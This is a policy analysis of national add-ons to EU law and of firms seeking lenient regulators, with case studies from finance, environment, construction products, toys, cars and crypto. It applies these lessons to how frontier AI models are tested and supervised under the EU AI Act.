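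### How much of the burden comes from add-ons

The most quoted estimate is that national choices cause 32% of the paperwork that businesses blame on the EU. It became known through the High Level Group on Administrative Burdens, which advised the Commission from 2007 to 2014 under Edmund Stoiber. The group's report, *Cutting Red Tape in Europe* (2014), attributes 4% to gold-plating and the other 28% to inefficient national, regional or local administration. Quoting 32% as the share due to gold-plating therefore overstates it eightfold. Of a total burden of €124 billion a year, gold-plating accounts for about €5 billion and inefficient administration for about €35 billion.

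A typical public procurement procedure took 77 days in Latvia and 241 in Malta. Stricter law did not cause Malta's delay, so repealing national additions to the rules would not have shortened it.

Consultants produced the estimate for the Commission with a formula. For each duty to provide information, they multiplied the cost of doing it once by the number of times businesses did it in a year. If a form takes two hours at €30 an hour, and 100,000 firms file it twice a year, the annual burden is €12 million. The formula assumes that every firm obeys the rule.

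The data were thin. For each policy area, the consultants interviewed businesses in six member states, added existing measurements from four countries and extrapolated to the rest. In the first round, covering 42 laws, they measured a fifth of the information duties and had experts estimate the others. An annex to the European Commission's *Action Programme for Reducing Administrative Burdens in the EU* (2009) states that aiming at "statistically valid results" would not have been cost-efficient, and that 32% of the burden "could be" the result of national choices. The main text uses "are" instead of "could be", and the Stoiber group's report repeats the firmer version.

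The estimate also counts only the cost of providing information, not the cost of changing a product. If a state sets a stricter pollution limit, the estimate includes the cost of a factory's emissions register but not the cost of its new filter. Tax and customs make up 70% of the total, and environmental law less than 1%. The 4% figure is therefore very weak evidence about add-ons in environmental or product law, where changing the product or plant is usually the expensive part.

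In the past, each national certifying body could make manufacturers of ship equipment repeat the same tests against the same standards, even if another recognised body had already certified the item. The European Commission left the savings from ending this practice out of its figures because it treated the cost as national in origin. The best-known estimate of what national add-ons cost therefore largely omits repeated testing by several countries, which AI developers might fear most.

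A separate count in the European Commission's main text suggests a similar scale. The 72 EU laws contained 486 information duties, which became more than 10,000 duties in national law. More than 700 of those, or roughly 7%, went beyond what the EU required. The two figures come from the same exercise, so they don't confirm each other, but the error would have to be very large for national additions to be the main source of burden.

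Neither figure includes benefits. Four of the Stoiber group's 15 members, from trade unions and environmental, consumer and health organisations, dissented from its final report. According to *Stoiber prescribing the wrong medicine* (2014), a statement from the European consumer organisation BEUC, they argued that cutting the overall cost of regulation would come at the expense of health, safety and the environment. They were objecting to the recommendations rather than the figures, but their objection also applies to the figures, because rules that impose a €5 billion burden could produce benefits worth more or less than that.

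### What the Davidson Review found in Britain

British business groups long claimed that their government implemented EU law more zealously than others. In 2004 the British Chambers of Commerce tried to prove it by counting words. In a sample of 100 directives, the British implementing rules were on average 334% as long as the directives. Thomas and Lynch-Wood (2008), in *Transposing European Union Law in the United Kingdom*, explain that this is a poor measure because extra words may clarify a duty or even lighten it. Word counts also depend on the language. Britain's rules on emissions trading had more than twice as many words as the directive and Germany's had fewer than the directive, perhaps partly because German joins nouns into single words.

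Businesses often want the extra wording that governments add when they put EU law into national law. A witness quoted in the House of Lords Select Committee on European Union's *Twenty-Second Report* said that firms ask above all for clarity, which EU law often lacks, and that people sometimes mistake this wording for gold-plating.

In 2005 the government asked Neil Davidson, a senior Scottish lawyer, to look for real cases of over-implementation. His review, published in 2006, invited evidence from the public, questioned government departments and studied particular laws in detail. It concluded that over-implementation might be less of a problem than critics alleged, both in absolute terms and compared with other EU countries. Many complaints were about the EU law itself, or about British rules that had nothing to do with the EU.

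The review found over-implementation in ten areas, including food hygiene, waste and financial services. In insurance, it recommended that the regulator stop making insurers check that every intermediary in a chain of sale was authorised, according to Insurance Times. The regulator itself authorised the intermediaries, so the insurers' checks look like duplication. Britain's yearly roadworthiness test for cars also went beyond EU requirements, but Britain had the test before it joined the EU, whose later rule required one only every two years. Yearly testing costs motorists more but catches faults such as worn brakes sooner.

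Davidson warned that the case studies could not support conclusions about British law as a whole. Thomas and Lynch-Wood add that the review ignored under-implementation and did not compare how strictly countries enforced the rules. Governments are reluctant to document under-implementation because the Commission might then take them to court. Davidson reported little evidence that Britain was stricter, but this finding is weak because the review had not examined enforcement. The review is good evidence against the claim that Britain gold-plated everything, but it doesn't show how often Britain added requirements.

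The UK Government's later *Gold-Plating Review* (2013) looks more precise. Over eighteen months, it examined 88 proposals for implementing EU measures. In 85% of them, the department added nothing to the EU minimum. Twelve kept existing British rules that were stricter, for reasons such as safety and animal welfare, and one would have added a new burden, but ministers rejected it. The government was assessing its own work, however, under a policy that told departments not to add anything. The count shows that a government can stop most new add-ons if it tries, but not how many older ones remained in force.

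### Selling investment funds across borders

Finance shows how national rules can add burdens even after one country has approved a product. Under the EU's passport system, a UCITS, the standard EU fund for ordinary savers, can be sold in every member state once one has authorised it. Host states kept their own advertising rules and fees, and some also kept a requirement to have a local agent.

In its 2018 proposal for a regulation on *facilitating cross-border distribution of collective investment funds*, the European Commission reported that the EU fund market was still largely national. Funds registered for sale only in their home country held 70% of all fund assets. Only 37% of UCITS, and about 3% of alternative funds such as hedge funds and private equity, were registered in more than three member states. The EU had 58,125 funds and the United States had 15,415, although the American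 market was larger. European funds were therefore much smaller on average and spread their fixed costs over fewer investors.

These numbers show that few funds crossed borders, but not that add-ons were the reason. The proposal lists other causes outside its scope: national taxes, banks that sell their own funds, and savers who prefer domestic products. Even fund companies and their associations, which had an interest in a high figure, put the cost of regulatory barriers at a modest 1% to 4% of a fund's expenses.

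The Commission expected its reforms to save €306 million to €440 million a year across all funds sold abroad. Funds registered outside their home market held about €4.3 trillion, so the saving is at most about €1 a year on a €10,000 investment, which is worth having but unlikely to persuade savers to buy a foreign fund.

The EU adopted the reforms in 2019 as a regulation and a directive. National authorities must publish their marketing rules and fees, and the fees must be in line with the cost of supervision. Host states may no longer require a physical local presence. The reforms limited some national marketing rules but left many in place.

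In 2023 ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, found greater harmonisation in areas of fund marketing where national rules had diverged. Its next report, ESMA (2026), found no significant change since. Funds from Luxembourg account for 59% of cross-border marketing notifications and funds from Ireland for 30%. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving more of the marketing rules from directives into a regulation, partly to minimise gold-plating, according to the law firm Arendt's summary, *EU Commission unveils market integration package*.

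The industry disagrees on how much this matters. ICI (2026), a trade body for fund companies, reports that UCITS sold across borders tend to have higher running charges than those sold in one country, and attributes this partly to national add-ons. Running a fund in several languages and through several sales networks also costs money, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the add-ons. Capelle (2026), writing for the European fund association, notes that cross-border funds have been gaining market share for a decade and does not expect the new package to be a "game changer".

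Most of these fund rules look like duplication, because the home authority has already approved the fund and a host authority learns little by registering it again for a fee. Checking advertisements is easier to defend, because a Polish official will spot a misleading claim in Polish that a Luxembourg official may miss.

### Banning commissions to financial advisers

Britain and the Netherlands went beyond EU financial law by banning some commissions paid to financial advisers. Banks and insurers had paid advisers a commission for each product sold, which gave advisers a reason to recommend whatever paid best. EU law at the time allowed such payments if the adviser disclosed them and they improved the service. Britain banned them for retail investment advice from 31 December 2012. After a scandal over overpriced insurance policies, the Netherlands banned them for mortgages, life insurance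 and other complex products in January 2013, and extended the ban to investment firms a year later.

Neither country had to break EU law. The investment directive let states add requirements in exceptional cases, if the additions were proportionate and addressed a particular risk in their own market, and if the state notified the Commission. In 2018 the EU itself introduced a narrower ban on commissions, which covers portfolio management and advisers who call themselves independent, but an adviser in Frankfurt who makes no such claim can still take them.

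The ban appears to have changed what advisers in Britain sold. A 2014 evaluation for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, and that product charges dropped by at least the amount of the old commissions. But some advisers raised their own fees, so not every customer paid less overall.

The main objection to these bans is that people who must pay for advice openly will go without it. In Britain, the share of retail investment products sold without advice rose from about 40% in 2011–12 to about two-thirds in 2014–15, according to a 2016 review by the Treasury and the regulator. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because online investment platforms were growing and several banks were closing their advice services. A Dutch evaluation in 2018 was broadly favourable and found advice less driven by sales, though some customers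 were reluctant to pay for it. Neither country had a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the bans achieved.

The Commission considered an EU-wide ban on commissions. Its financial services commissioner argued that products carrying them cost investors about 35% more on average. That figure overstates what investors would save under a ban, because it includes payment for advice, which customers elsewhere pay for separately. After strong opposition from banks and several governments, the Commission proposed in 2023 to ban commissions only on sales made without advice.

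The commission bans probably raised protection for people who still took advice, and may have reduced it for people who stopped. Either way, the bans did not duplicate other measures, because nobody else was removing the adviser's conflict of interest, and a second disclosure form would not have removed it.

### Why environmental law allows stricter rules

States have much more freedom in environmental law. Article 193 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state keep or introduce stricter protection than a shared environmental measure requires. The state must notify the Commission and respect the rest of the treaties, but it does not need new scientific evidence or approval. A state departing from a single-market law such as the AI Act must meet the far harder conditions of Article 114.

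In 2005, the Court of Justice showed how far this freedom goes in case C-6/03. The operator of a landfill in Rhineland-Palatinate wanted to keep burying waste that had received only mechanical treatment. The EU's landfill directive required states to reduce in stages the amount of biodegradable municipal waste they buried, to 35% of the 1995 amount by 2016. Germany's tight limits on organic content applied earlier and also covered other kinds of waste. The operator argued that these limits were disproportionate.

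The Court held that the German rules were lawful because they pursued the directive's aim further and sooner. It also held that the EU's principle of proportionality did not apply to the parts that were stricter than the directive, as long as no other treaty rule was involved. EU law therefore gave the operator almost no defence against those parts, though a German court could still test them against German constitutional law.

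Lorenzo Squintani's *Beyond Minimum Harmonisation* (2019), a comparative study of European environmental law, distinguishes gold-plating from "green-plating", in which states exceed EU requirements to protect the environment. The distinction is useful because it requires asking why a state added a requirement, but it is not conclusive, since a government can call any extra paperwork green.

An EU directive required home sellers to show buyers an energy-efficiency certificate, valid for up to ten years. The British government wanted a new certificate for every sale. When critics complained of gold-plating, it replied that it was "green-plating", as Thomas and Lynch-Wood recount. But a house sold twice in three years, with the same boiler and windows, would have needed two identical certificates. A parliamentary committee found that the government had not justified going further than the directive.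 After surveyors took the government to court, it consulted again and relaxed the rule for the time being.

Fear of being accused of gold-plating can also stop governments from adding useful rules. When Britain implemented the EU's directive on liability for environmental damage, the environment department kept to the minimum required, even though its own analysis had suggested that going further could bring a net public benefit. A committee of MPs criticised the department for being too afraid of the accusation to defend the environment.

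### Dutch air-quality limits and building permits

The Netherlands added to EU air-quality rules almost by accident. A 1999 directive set limits for air pollutants, including fine particles from 2005 and nitrogen dioxide from 2010, which governments had to meet but largely in their own way. A Dutch decree of 2001 required public authorities to observe the limits whenever they used a power that could affect air quality, such as approving a road, a housing estate or a business park.

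The consequences were severe in a small, crowded country with heavy traffic. Opponents could challenge a permit if pollution at the site already exceeded a limit or would once the project was finished. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled a series of plans because authorities had not shown that the limits would be met. Much of the pollution came from existing roads or from abroad, and some of the projects would have made very little difference to it.

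Other countries had the same limits but could keep building when they exceeded them, because their law did not tie the limits to each permit in this way. In 2011 the Court of Justice took a similar view of a related directive on national emission ceilings. It held that the Netherlands did not have to refuse permits for three coal-fired power stations just because the country might exceed its ceiling.

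The Dutch government loosened the link in steps. A 2005 decree let authorities offset extra pollution in one place against improvements nearby. A 2007 law exempted projects that did not contribute "significantly" to pollution. From 2009 the exemption covered contributions of up to 3% of the yearly limit, or 1.2 micrograms per cubic metre for nitrogen dioxide. Larger projects went into a national programme that set their expected pollution against measures such as cleaner buses and lower speed limits. The Commission also gave the country more time to meet the pollution limits.

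The original rule did more than duplicate existing law. It gave residents a way to enforce a limit that the government might otherwise have quietly missed, and it pushed air pollution up the political agenda. But it penalised the wrong decision, because a court could block a new housing estate but could not remove the lorries already on the motorway beside it. The revised system targeted total pollution, but it relied on forecasts that residents found harder to challenge.

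### Germany's second approval for construction products

In product law, states have less room to set stricter rules, because shared rules are meant to let a product approved once be sold throughout the EU. The CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Germany nevertheless required some CE-marked construction products to have a national approval and a second mark, a "Ü", before builders could use them. The Commission took Germany to the Court of Justice over pipe seals, mineral wool insulation, and industrial doors and gates.

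Germany argued that the European standards had gaps. The standard for mineral wool, for example, did not cover the material's tendency to smoulder. The German states were responsible for the safety of buildings and did not want to wait for a European committee to improve the standard. The Commission answered that a manufacturer who had met the standard was entitled to sell the product, and that a state that thought a standard inadequate or a product dangerous could use the procedures in the directive on construction products.

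In October 2014 the Court ruled against Germany in case C-100/13 because Germany had dealt with the alleged gaps on its own, for a whole class of products, instead of using the directive's procedures. If every state could do the same, the CE mark would be worth little. The Court did not decide whether the insulation was safe enough.

Germany stopped requiring the second mark for such products in 2016. It instead objected formally to several European standards, including one for wooden floors that did not cover the release of harmful vapours. The Commission refused to withdraw or restrict the standards. Germany sued and lost, first in 2019 and finally in December 2020.

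The German approvals contained both kinds of add-on. The Berlin institute that issued them rechecked properties the CE tests already covered, and it also tested for smouldering, which the standard had left out. The Court ruled out both, because the directive did not allow a country to defend an extra test on the grounds that it was useful. Six years after the judgment, Germany had not obtained the changes it wanted through the procedure the Court had told it to use.

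### Germany's stricter limits for toys

Germany did use the treaty's procedure after a 2009 directive set new limits for harmful substances in toys. It asked under Article 114(4) to keep its older national limits for lead, arsenic, mercury, antimony and barium, and for nitrosamines, which can cause cancer and occur in rubber. The Commission approved the nitrosamine limits, which were at most a fifth of the EU's. It approved the lead and barium limits only until July 2013, and rejected those for arsenic, mercury and antimony.

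The argument over those three was about how to measure exposure. Germany limited the amount a child's body could absorb in a day, while the new EU rules limited the amount a toy could release, with different values for different materials. To compare the two, the Commission used figures from an existing test standard that converted the German limits into the same unit.

| Substance (mg per kg of toy material) | German limit, converted | EU limit, dry or powdery | EU limit, liquid or sticky | EU limit, scraped off |
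|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimony | 60 | 45 | 11.3 | 560 |
| Arsenic | 25 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47 |
| Mercury | 60 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 94 |

The German limits were stricter for material that a child scrapes off with its teeth, such as paint, and looser for chalk, modelling clay and finger paint. The EU's limits differ widely between materials because the EU assumes that a child swallows about 8 milligrams of scraped-off material a day, 100 of dry material and 400 of liquid or sticky material. For antimony, each of the three limits allows roughly the same daily dose, about 4.5 micrograms. A single limit of 60 milligrams per kilogram allows about half a microgram from paint on a wooden block but 24 micrograms from liquid or sticky material.

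Germany objected that its real limit was the daily amount absorbed, whatever the material, and that the EU values allowed more of these metals than before to come off some toys. A state may rely on its own assessment of a risk, even when the Commission's experts disagree, but it must prove that its rule protects health better than the EU's. The General Court found in 2014 that Germany had not proved this for arsenic, antimony and mercury, and the Court of Justice dismissed Germany's appeal in July 2015 (case C-360/14 P).

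The outcome for lead was different. The General Court annulled the Commission's decision to approve the German limit only temporarily, because the Commission's reasoning contradicted itself. The EU's food safety agency had concluded in 2010 that there was no known safe level of lead. In 2017 the EU cut its own lead limits to about a seventh of their former level, and the new limits have applied since October 2018. Germany had been right to distrust the shared rule on lead, and its persistence may have helped to change it. Its longer-established limits for the other three metals turned out not to be clearly safer than the EU's, though this was hard to see without converting the units.

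### What carries over to re-testing an AI model

Giving several member states the power to test a frontier model that the Commission had already evaluated would protect people only if the extra tests could reveal something new. Ship equipment that passes a test against one standard should pass the same test again. Red-teaming is less repeatable, so a team of biologists might find a danger that an earlier team of programmers missed. Repeating a fixed set of questions on the same version of the model would probably add little, like issuing a second energy certificate for an unchanged house.

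The German insulation case applies well to frontier AI. Tests for AI models are new and probably have gaps. A state could be right that a test is missing and still have no power to impose it, just as Germany could not impose a smouldering test. It could ask the AI Office to act, but Germany tried for six years to get construction standards corrected without success, which suggests that asking may not work. A late correction to an insulation standard still protects the next buyer, whose insulation will stay in the wall for decades. Developers may replace a frontier model several times in six years, so a correction that took that long could come too late for the models that prompted it.

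Strictness would also be harder to compare for AI models than for toys. Germany and the Commission disagreed about three metals in toys, but both could express their limits in milligrams per kilogram. No such unit exists for how much help a model gives to someone planning a cyberattack. One authority might measure the share of tasks the model completes, while another measures how much faster a novice works with its help. A state would therefore struggle to prove that its test was stricter, and the Commission would find it equally hard to prove that the test added nothing.

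Local conditions are a much weaker reason for stricter national rules on frontier AI. Dutch planners had to deal with air quality beside a particular motorway, and British regulators with how British financial advisers were paid. A model's dangerous abilities are the same everywhere, so sharing one good test is more valuable than repeating it, whereas the Dutch commission ban could not protect savers in Spain. A state has a stronger case for examining what differs locally, such as how the model handles requests in the country's language or how a local hospital uses it.

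Unlike a wooden block, a model can also change after approval, because its developer can update it on its servers overnight. This is a good reason to test a model again when it changes, but a single supervisor could do that, so it does not justify having 27 authorities test the same version.

Dealing with several authorities would also burden AI developers differently from investment funds. Fees and repeated registrations weigh on a small fund. A company that spends billions on training can afford the fees, but it has few safety researchers to spare for answering each authority's questions. Deep testing may also require access to the model's weights, and each additional authority that received a copy would create another opportunity for theft. A fund manager takes no comparable risk by sending the same prospectus to ten regulators.

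## How firms choose a lenient authority, and whether AI developers can

A company that sells in several countries might look for the easiest authority to deal with. This benefits the company if it can choose its authority, that authority's approval is valid wherever the company sells, authorities differ in strictness, and moving between them is cheap. Carmakers, crypto firms and banks have all worked under systems that met most of these conditions. The AI Act removes most of the choice for frontier models but leaves some smaller opportunities to choose, mainly for companies that build on those models.

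### The choice as a cost comparison

A firm that cares only about money would add up three costs for each country:

Total cost = C + (p × F) + M

A firm should move to another country if it would save more on compliance and expected penalties than it would spend on moving. The expected penalty is the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size.

The following numbers are invented. A firm based in country A sells in both A and B. A's authority requires tests that cost €10 million, and there is a 10% chance that it will fine the firm €60 million. B's authority requires tests that cost €4 million, and there is a 2% chance that it will impose the same fine. Moving from A to B costs €5 million.

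| Invented example, € million | Compliance | Expected penalty | Moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Move to B, with a passport | 4 | 1.2 | 5 | 10.2 |
| Move to B, if A's rule covers everything sold in A | 10 | 6 | 5 | 21 |

With a passport, B's approval lets the firm keep selling in A, so moving saves €5.8 million. Enforcement also matters. Even if B required the same €10 million of tests, its rarer fines would save the firm €4.8 million, almost enough to pay for the move.

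If A's rule covers everything sold in A, moving wastes money because A's authority keeps its power over the firm. (The firm also has to satisfy B for its sales there, but that cost is the same wherever it is based.) The firm can avoid A's authority only by leaving A's market, which makes sense if its profit there, before these costs, is below €16 million.

The comparison does not account for the possibility that customers trust a strict authority's approval more, or that a cheap test finds as many faults as an expensive one. A firm that picks the cheaper authority is therefore not necessarily selling a more dangerous product.

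### Car approvals before the diesel scandal

The EU's old system for approving cars made regulatory arbitrage easy. Under a 2007 directive, a carmaker could take a new model to the approval authority of any member state, and that state's approval let it sell the model in all of them. To switch authorities, the carmaker had to do little more than send the paperwork and a test car to a different office. It also paid the laboratory that did the testing.

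Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory test and fully controlled nitrogen oxide emissions only during it. US authorities exposed this in September 2015, after researchers there had measured emissions on the road. Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom had all issued approvals for the company, according to AJOT's *Germany, U.K., Risk EU Court Fight in Wake of Volkswagen Scandal*. Luxembourg, which has no major carmaker, had approved some Audi models.

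In December 2016 the European Commission opened legal proceedings against seven member states. DW's *EU legal action over VW scandal* (2016) reports that Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Britain had not imposed the kind of penalties Volkswagen faced in the United States, and that the laws of the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Greece did not provide for fining carmakers over such violations. The Commission also accused Germany and Britain of withholding findings from their own investigations. Seven months later it was still asking the first four countries why they had not penalised the company, according to WiredGov's *Car emissions* (2017).

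In the cost comparison, F was zero in three countries because the law contained no penalty. In the other four, p looked very low, since the authorities had imposed no penalties even after the cheating became public. German prosecutors did fine Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, but by then the cars had been on the road for years.

None of this proves that Volkswagen chose its authorities for their leniency. It is a German company with a Spanish subsidiary, and Germany's authority may instead have been easy on a large domestic employer. Under the passport, the consequences still reached other countries, because a driver in Denmark was relying on a check made in Germany.

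Other authorities could do little about an approval they distrusted. In 2016 German officials suspected that some Fiat Chrysler cars turned down their emission controls after about 22 minutes, just longer than the official test of about 20 minutes. Italy had approved the cars and defended them, so Germany had to ask the Commission to mediate, and the Commission opened a case against Italy in 2017.

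The EU replaced the directive with Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. The Commission can now test cars that are already on sale, order recalls across the EU, and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per vehicle unless member states have already penalised the same breach. Each member state must also check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year. The Commission periodically assesses the approval authorities.

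Carmakers can still choose where to apply, and an approval is still valid everywhere. The reform mainly raised the expected penalty, so choosing a lenient authority offers less protection from a fine.

### Crypto licences in Malta

Crypto firms, such as bitcoin exchanges, have a similar choice, because a licence from one member state under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) lets them serve customers in all of them. Malta had introduced its own crypto law in 2018, as its financial regulator points out (MFSA, 2025), so it was ready early. Several large international exchanges got their EU licences there.

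ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, examined how Malta had licensed one such firm and published its findings in July 2025. According to BusinessNow.mt, Malta fully met expectations on staff and resources, largely met them on supervision, and only partially met them on authorisation. Several "material issues" were still unresolved when it granted the licence. The MFSA, Malta's regulator, emphasised that it was "largely meeting expectations" overall. That is a fair summary of the three ratings, but authorisation matters most for arbitrage because other countries have to accept the licence.

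The review is weak evidence that Malta was more lenient than its rivals, because it covered one firm and did not compare Malta's decision with similar ones elsewhere. It also doesn't show why the firm applied in Malta, where officials had several years' experience with crypto. ESMA addressed recommendations to every national authority licensing crypto firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025). The recommendations covered matters such as business models and IT systems (Hogan Lovells, *MICA CASP authorisations*).

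In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian authorities reported significant differences in how countries supervised crypto firms and asked for ESMA to take over supervision of the most important ones, according to Harneys' *European authorities advocate for a stronger MiCA framework* (2025). Their complaint is more credible because they were offering to give up some of their own power, though the change would also have taken away an advantage Malta had over them.

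The Commission proposed central supervision of crypto firms in December 2025, as part of a larger financial markets package. The member states agreed their position on the package in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Savings and investments union*, 2026). Under their version, ESMA would supervise only an estimated ten to fifteen crypto firms, and national authorities could pause most of ESMA's decisions (Mulder, *EU Friday*, 2026). The European Central Bank then backed giving ESMA the power to license, supervise and penalise crypto firms (CryptoDesk, *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision*, 2026).

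In December the European Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for a version in which ESMA would supervise "significant" crypto firms, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the final law. Both versions would let smaller firms keep choosing a national authority, so a growing firm might try to stay just below the threshold.

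### Different examiners for the same bank

The best evidence that authorities apply identical rules differently comes from American banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2014) compares state and federal examiners at the same bank, using a rule that made them take turns. Simply comparing banks under strict and lenient supervisors would be misleading, because weak banks may seek out the lenient ones.

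Under that rule, state and federal examiners alternated every 12 or 18 months at most state-chartered banks, and the banks could not choose whose turn it was. Each examination produced a rating from 1, the best, to 5, based on matters such as capital, loan quality and management. The study used ratings from 1996 to 2010 and covered only banks that started each turn with a rating of 1 or 2, because weaker banks were not in the rotation.

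Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse, and state examiners made the rest. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which partly reversed the federal decisions. The gap was largest in the management score, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

The later history of the banks suggests that federal examiners were not simply too harsh. A bank was more likely to fail later if its state examiners had been much more lenient than its federal ones. States with relatively lenient examiners also had more bank failures. When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, which fits the idea that these examiners were making them face real problems.

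Agarwal and colleagues attribute the state examiners' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and to shortages of money and skilled staff. They found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. They also reject the explanation that the alternation was a sensible division of labour, with a quick state check followed by a thorough federal one. State examiners reversed federal downgrades, and they became more lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when a bank most needs a thorough examination.

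The rotation shows that supervisors differed, but it can't show that banks shopped for lenient ones, because it gave them no choice of supervisor. Separate evidence suggests that banks did shop. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were. They also cite Countrywide, a huge American mortgage lender, which changed its legal status in 2007 and so came under a different regulator. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, it moved because its existing regulators had begun to scrutinise its property valuations and disliked some of its riskier mortgages. This is a clear case of regulatory arbitrage. A year later Countrywide was in serious trouble and Bank of America bought it.

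European banks offer a test of differences in the rules themselves. Before the financial crisis, EU law on bank capital gave national authorities 152 options and discretions, most of which allowed them to be more lenient. For example, a country could let banks wait longer before counting an unpaid loan as a default (Maddaloni and Scopelliti, 2019, *Prudential regulation, national differences and banking stability*).

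In *Rules and discretion(s) in prudential regulation and supervision*, Maddaloni and Scopelliti (2019) counted how many of these options each country used and checked which of 696 banks in 17 countries needed public support between 2008 and 2010. Each additional lenient option was associated with a 0.44 percentage point higher probability of support. The most lenient country used 22 more options than the strictest, which implies a difference of 9.68 percentage points, a large gap given that the average probability was about 16%.

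The estimate only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it leaves out three of the 17 countries. Maddaloni and Scopelliti also acknowledge that countries may have chosen options that suited the banks they already had, so the options may not have caused the later trouble. A country with a property bubble, for instance, might have had both lenient rules and failing banks. Discretion also had mixed effects. Where supervisors decided on leniency bank by bank, banks held more liquid assets, perhaps to impress the supervisor.

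The American study is stronger evidence because it compares each bank with itself. The European study is still useful because it covers national options within a shared EU law, which is closer to the situation under the AI Act. Neither study suggests that a firm has to relocate for lenient supervision to do damage.

### Why developers cannot choose a supervisor for their models

Under the AI Act, frontier developers have almost no choice of authority. The Commission alone supervises their models, and a model needs no approval before release, so no member state can issue an approval that the others must accept.

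In the cost comparison, C and p × F are therefore the same throughout the EU, so moving within it only adds M. Leaving the EU doesn't help, because the Act works like A's rule in the invented example. A single supervisor may still be lenient, but a developer can't get a more lenient one by moving.

Volkswagen, by contrast, could choose from more than two dozen approval authorities before 2015, and under the GDPR the same AI developers can change their lead authority by moving their European headquarters.

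National authorities still supervise most of the systems that other companies build on frontier models, so arbitrage is more plausible there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. A €400,000 bill would be trivial for a frontier developer, but it might give a small software firm a good reason to look for a way around the rules.

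Yew and colleagues list ways in which firms might obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. A firm could try to stay outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or get itself into a category with lighter duties. They note that there is little documentation of firms doing this so far, and they often argue from other industries. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified. Such examples make avoidance plausible but don't show that AI companies are doing it.

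### National test environments

Ahern (2025) warns in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that companies may engage in "sandbox arbitrage" if authorities interpret the Act differently in their regulatory sandboxes, the supervised environments for testing new AI systems.

Some of the conditions for choosing a lenient authority are already in place. A company can apply to a sandbox outside its home country, which costs much less than moving an office. The Act also requires participation in one country's sandbox to have the same legal effects throughout the EU. Companies that follow sandbox guidance are protected from fines under the Act. If that protection also holds in every country, a company could use generous guidance from one authority to avoid a fine from another.

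Governments also have a reason to make their sandboxes attractive. Ahern points out that countries want to be where AI businesses launch, and cites research linking earlier fintech sandboxes to more venture investment. By 2024 about 70% of member states had a fintech sandbox. Many of these sandboxes had no basis in legislation, and some had no transparent rules, which left regulators a great deal of discretion.

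But a place in an AI sandbox gives a company less than a car approval or a crypto licence does. The authority cannot relax the Act's rules, and a company that completes the tests still has to show that its system complies and stays liable for any damage it causes. Ahern is therefore also concerned that companies may not find the sandboxes attractive enough to join.

Sandbox arbitrage remains conjecture. Ahern described the state of national sandboxes in June 2025, when most countries were still planning theirs, and lawmakers have since given them until August 2027. Sandbox arbitrage would also do little for a frontier developer, because national sandboxes are mainly for AI systems, small companies get priority, and even a generous national authority cannot excuse a developer from the Commission's rules on models.

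### Choosing a certifier

Some products need a certificate from a notified body before release. The manufacturer can usually choose a notified body in any member state, pays for its work, and can use the certificate throughout the EU. This is the part of the AI Act most similar to the old system for cars.

In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an artificial hip whose design resembled one already recalled for harming patients. They found certifiers willing to approve it. The investigation is direct evidence that a medical device manufacturer could find a lenient certifier if it looked for one. The EU has since tightened its rules on certifiers.

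An AI company that seeks certification must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. This stops it from applying to several and keeping the best result, but it can still ask around first and apply to the one with a reputation for being the most lenient.

Few frontier developers could choose a lenient certifier, because models don't need a certificate and the Commission arranges certification for the systems the AI Office supervises. The choice matters more to a company that builds a frontier model into a medical device. A lenient certifier might accept weak evidence that the device works, and the device could then go on sale in every member state. The duties for AI in such products don't apply until August 2028, so there is no record yet of AI companies choosing certifiers for their leniency.

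### Splitting the model from the product

Article 75 mainly gives the AI Office supervision of products whose maker also made the model, so a developer that preferred national supervisors could let an unrelated company build and sell the product. Yew and colleagues discuss similar ways companies might avoid the Act's more demanding roles.

This would be an odd way to seek leniency, because the product would have a potential supervisor in every country where it was sold instead of one in Brussels, and no national authority could protect it from the others. The developer would also give up its direct relationship with customers and part of the profit. The plan might still work if most national authorities did nothing, because the expected penalty would be close to zero almost everywhere, but a single active authority in a large country would spoil it.

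Splits of this kind are common, but they have ordinary commercial explanations. Microsoft was already selling assistants built on OpenAI's models in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. The evidence of arbitrage would be stronger if a developer handed an existing European product to an outside company soon after the AI Office began investigating it.

### Releasing later in the EU

Delayed release is the best-documented response to EU rules. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU until July 2023, months after launching it elsewhere, while the Irish data-protection authority asked for more information. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing models from the EU and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple also held back its iPhone AI features from the EU that year, citing the Digital Markets Act, and released them there in 2025.

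These delays show that EU law affects where companies release AI products, although the disputes were mainly about data protection and competition rather than the AI Act. The companies gave up European sales for a time, like the firm in the invented example that leaves country A. They did not find a more lenient authority to approve their products, so the delays are not arbitrage between authorities.

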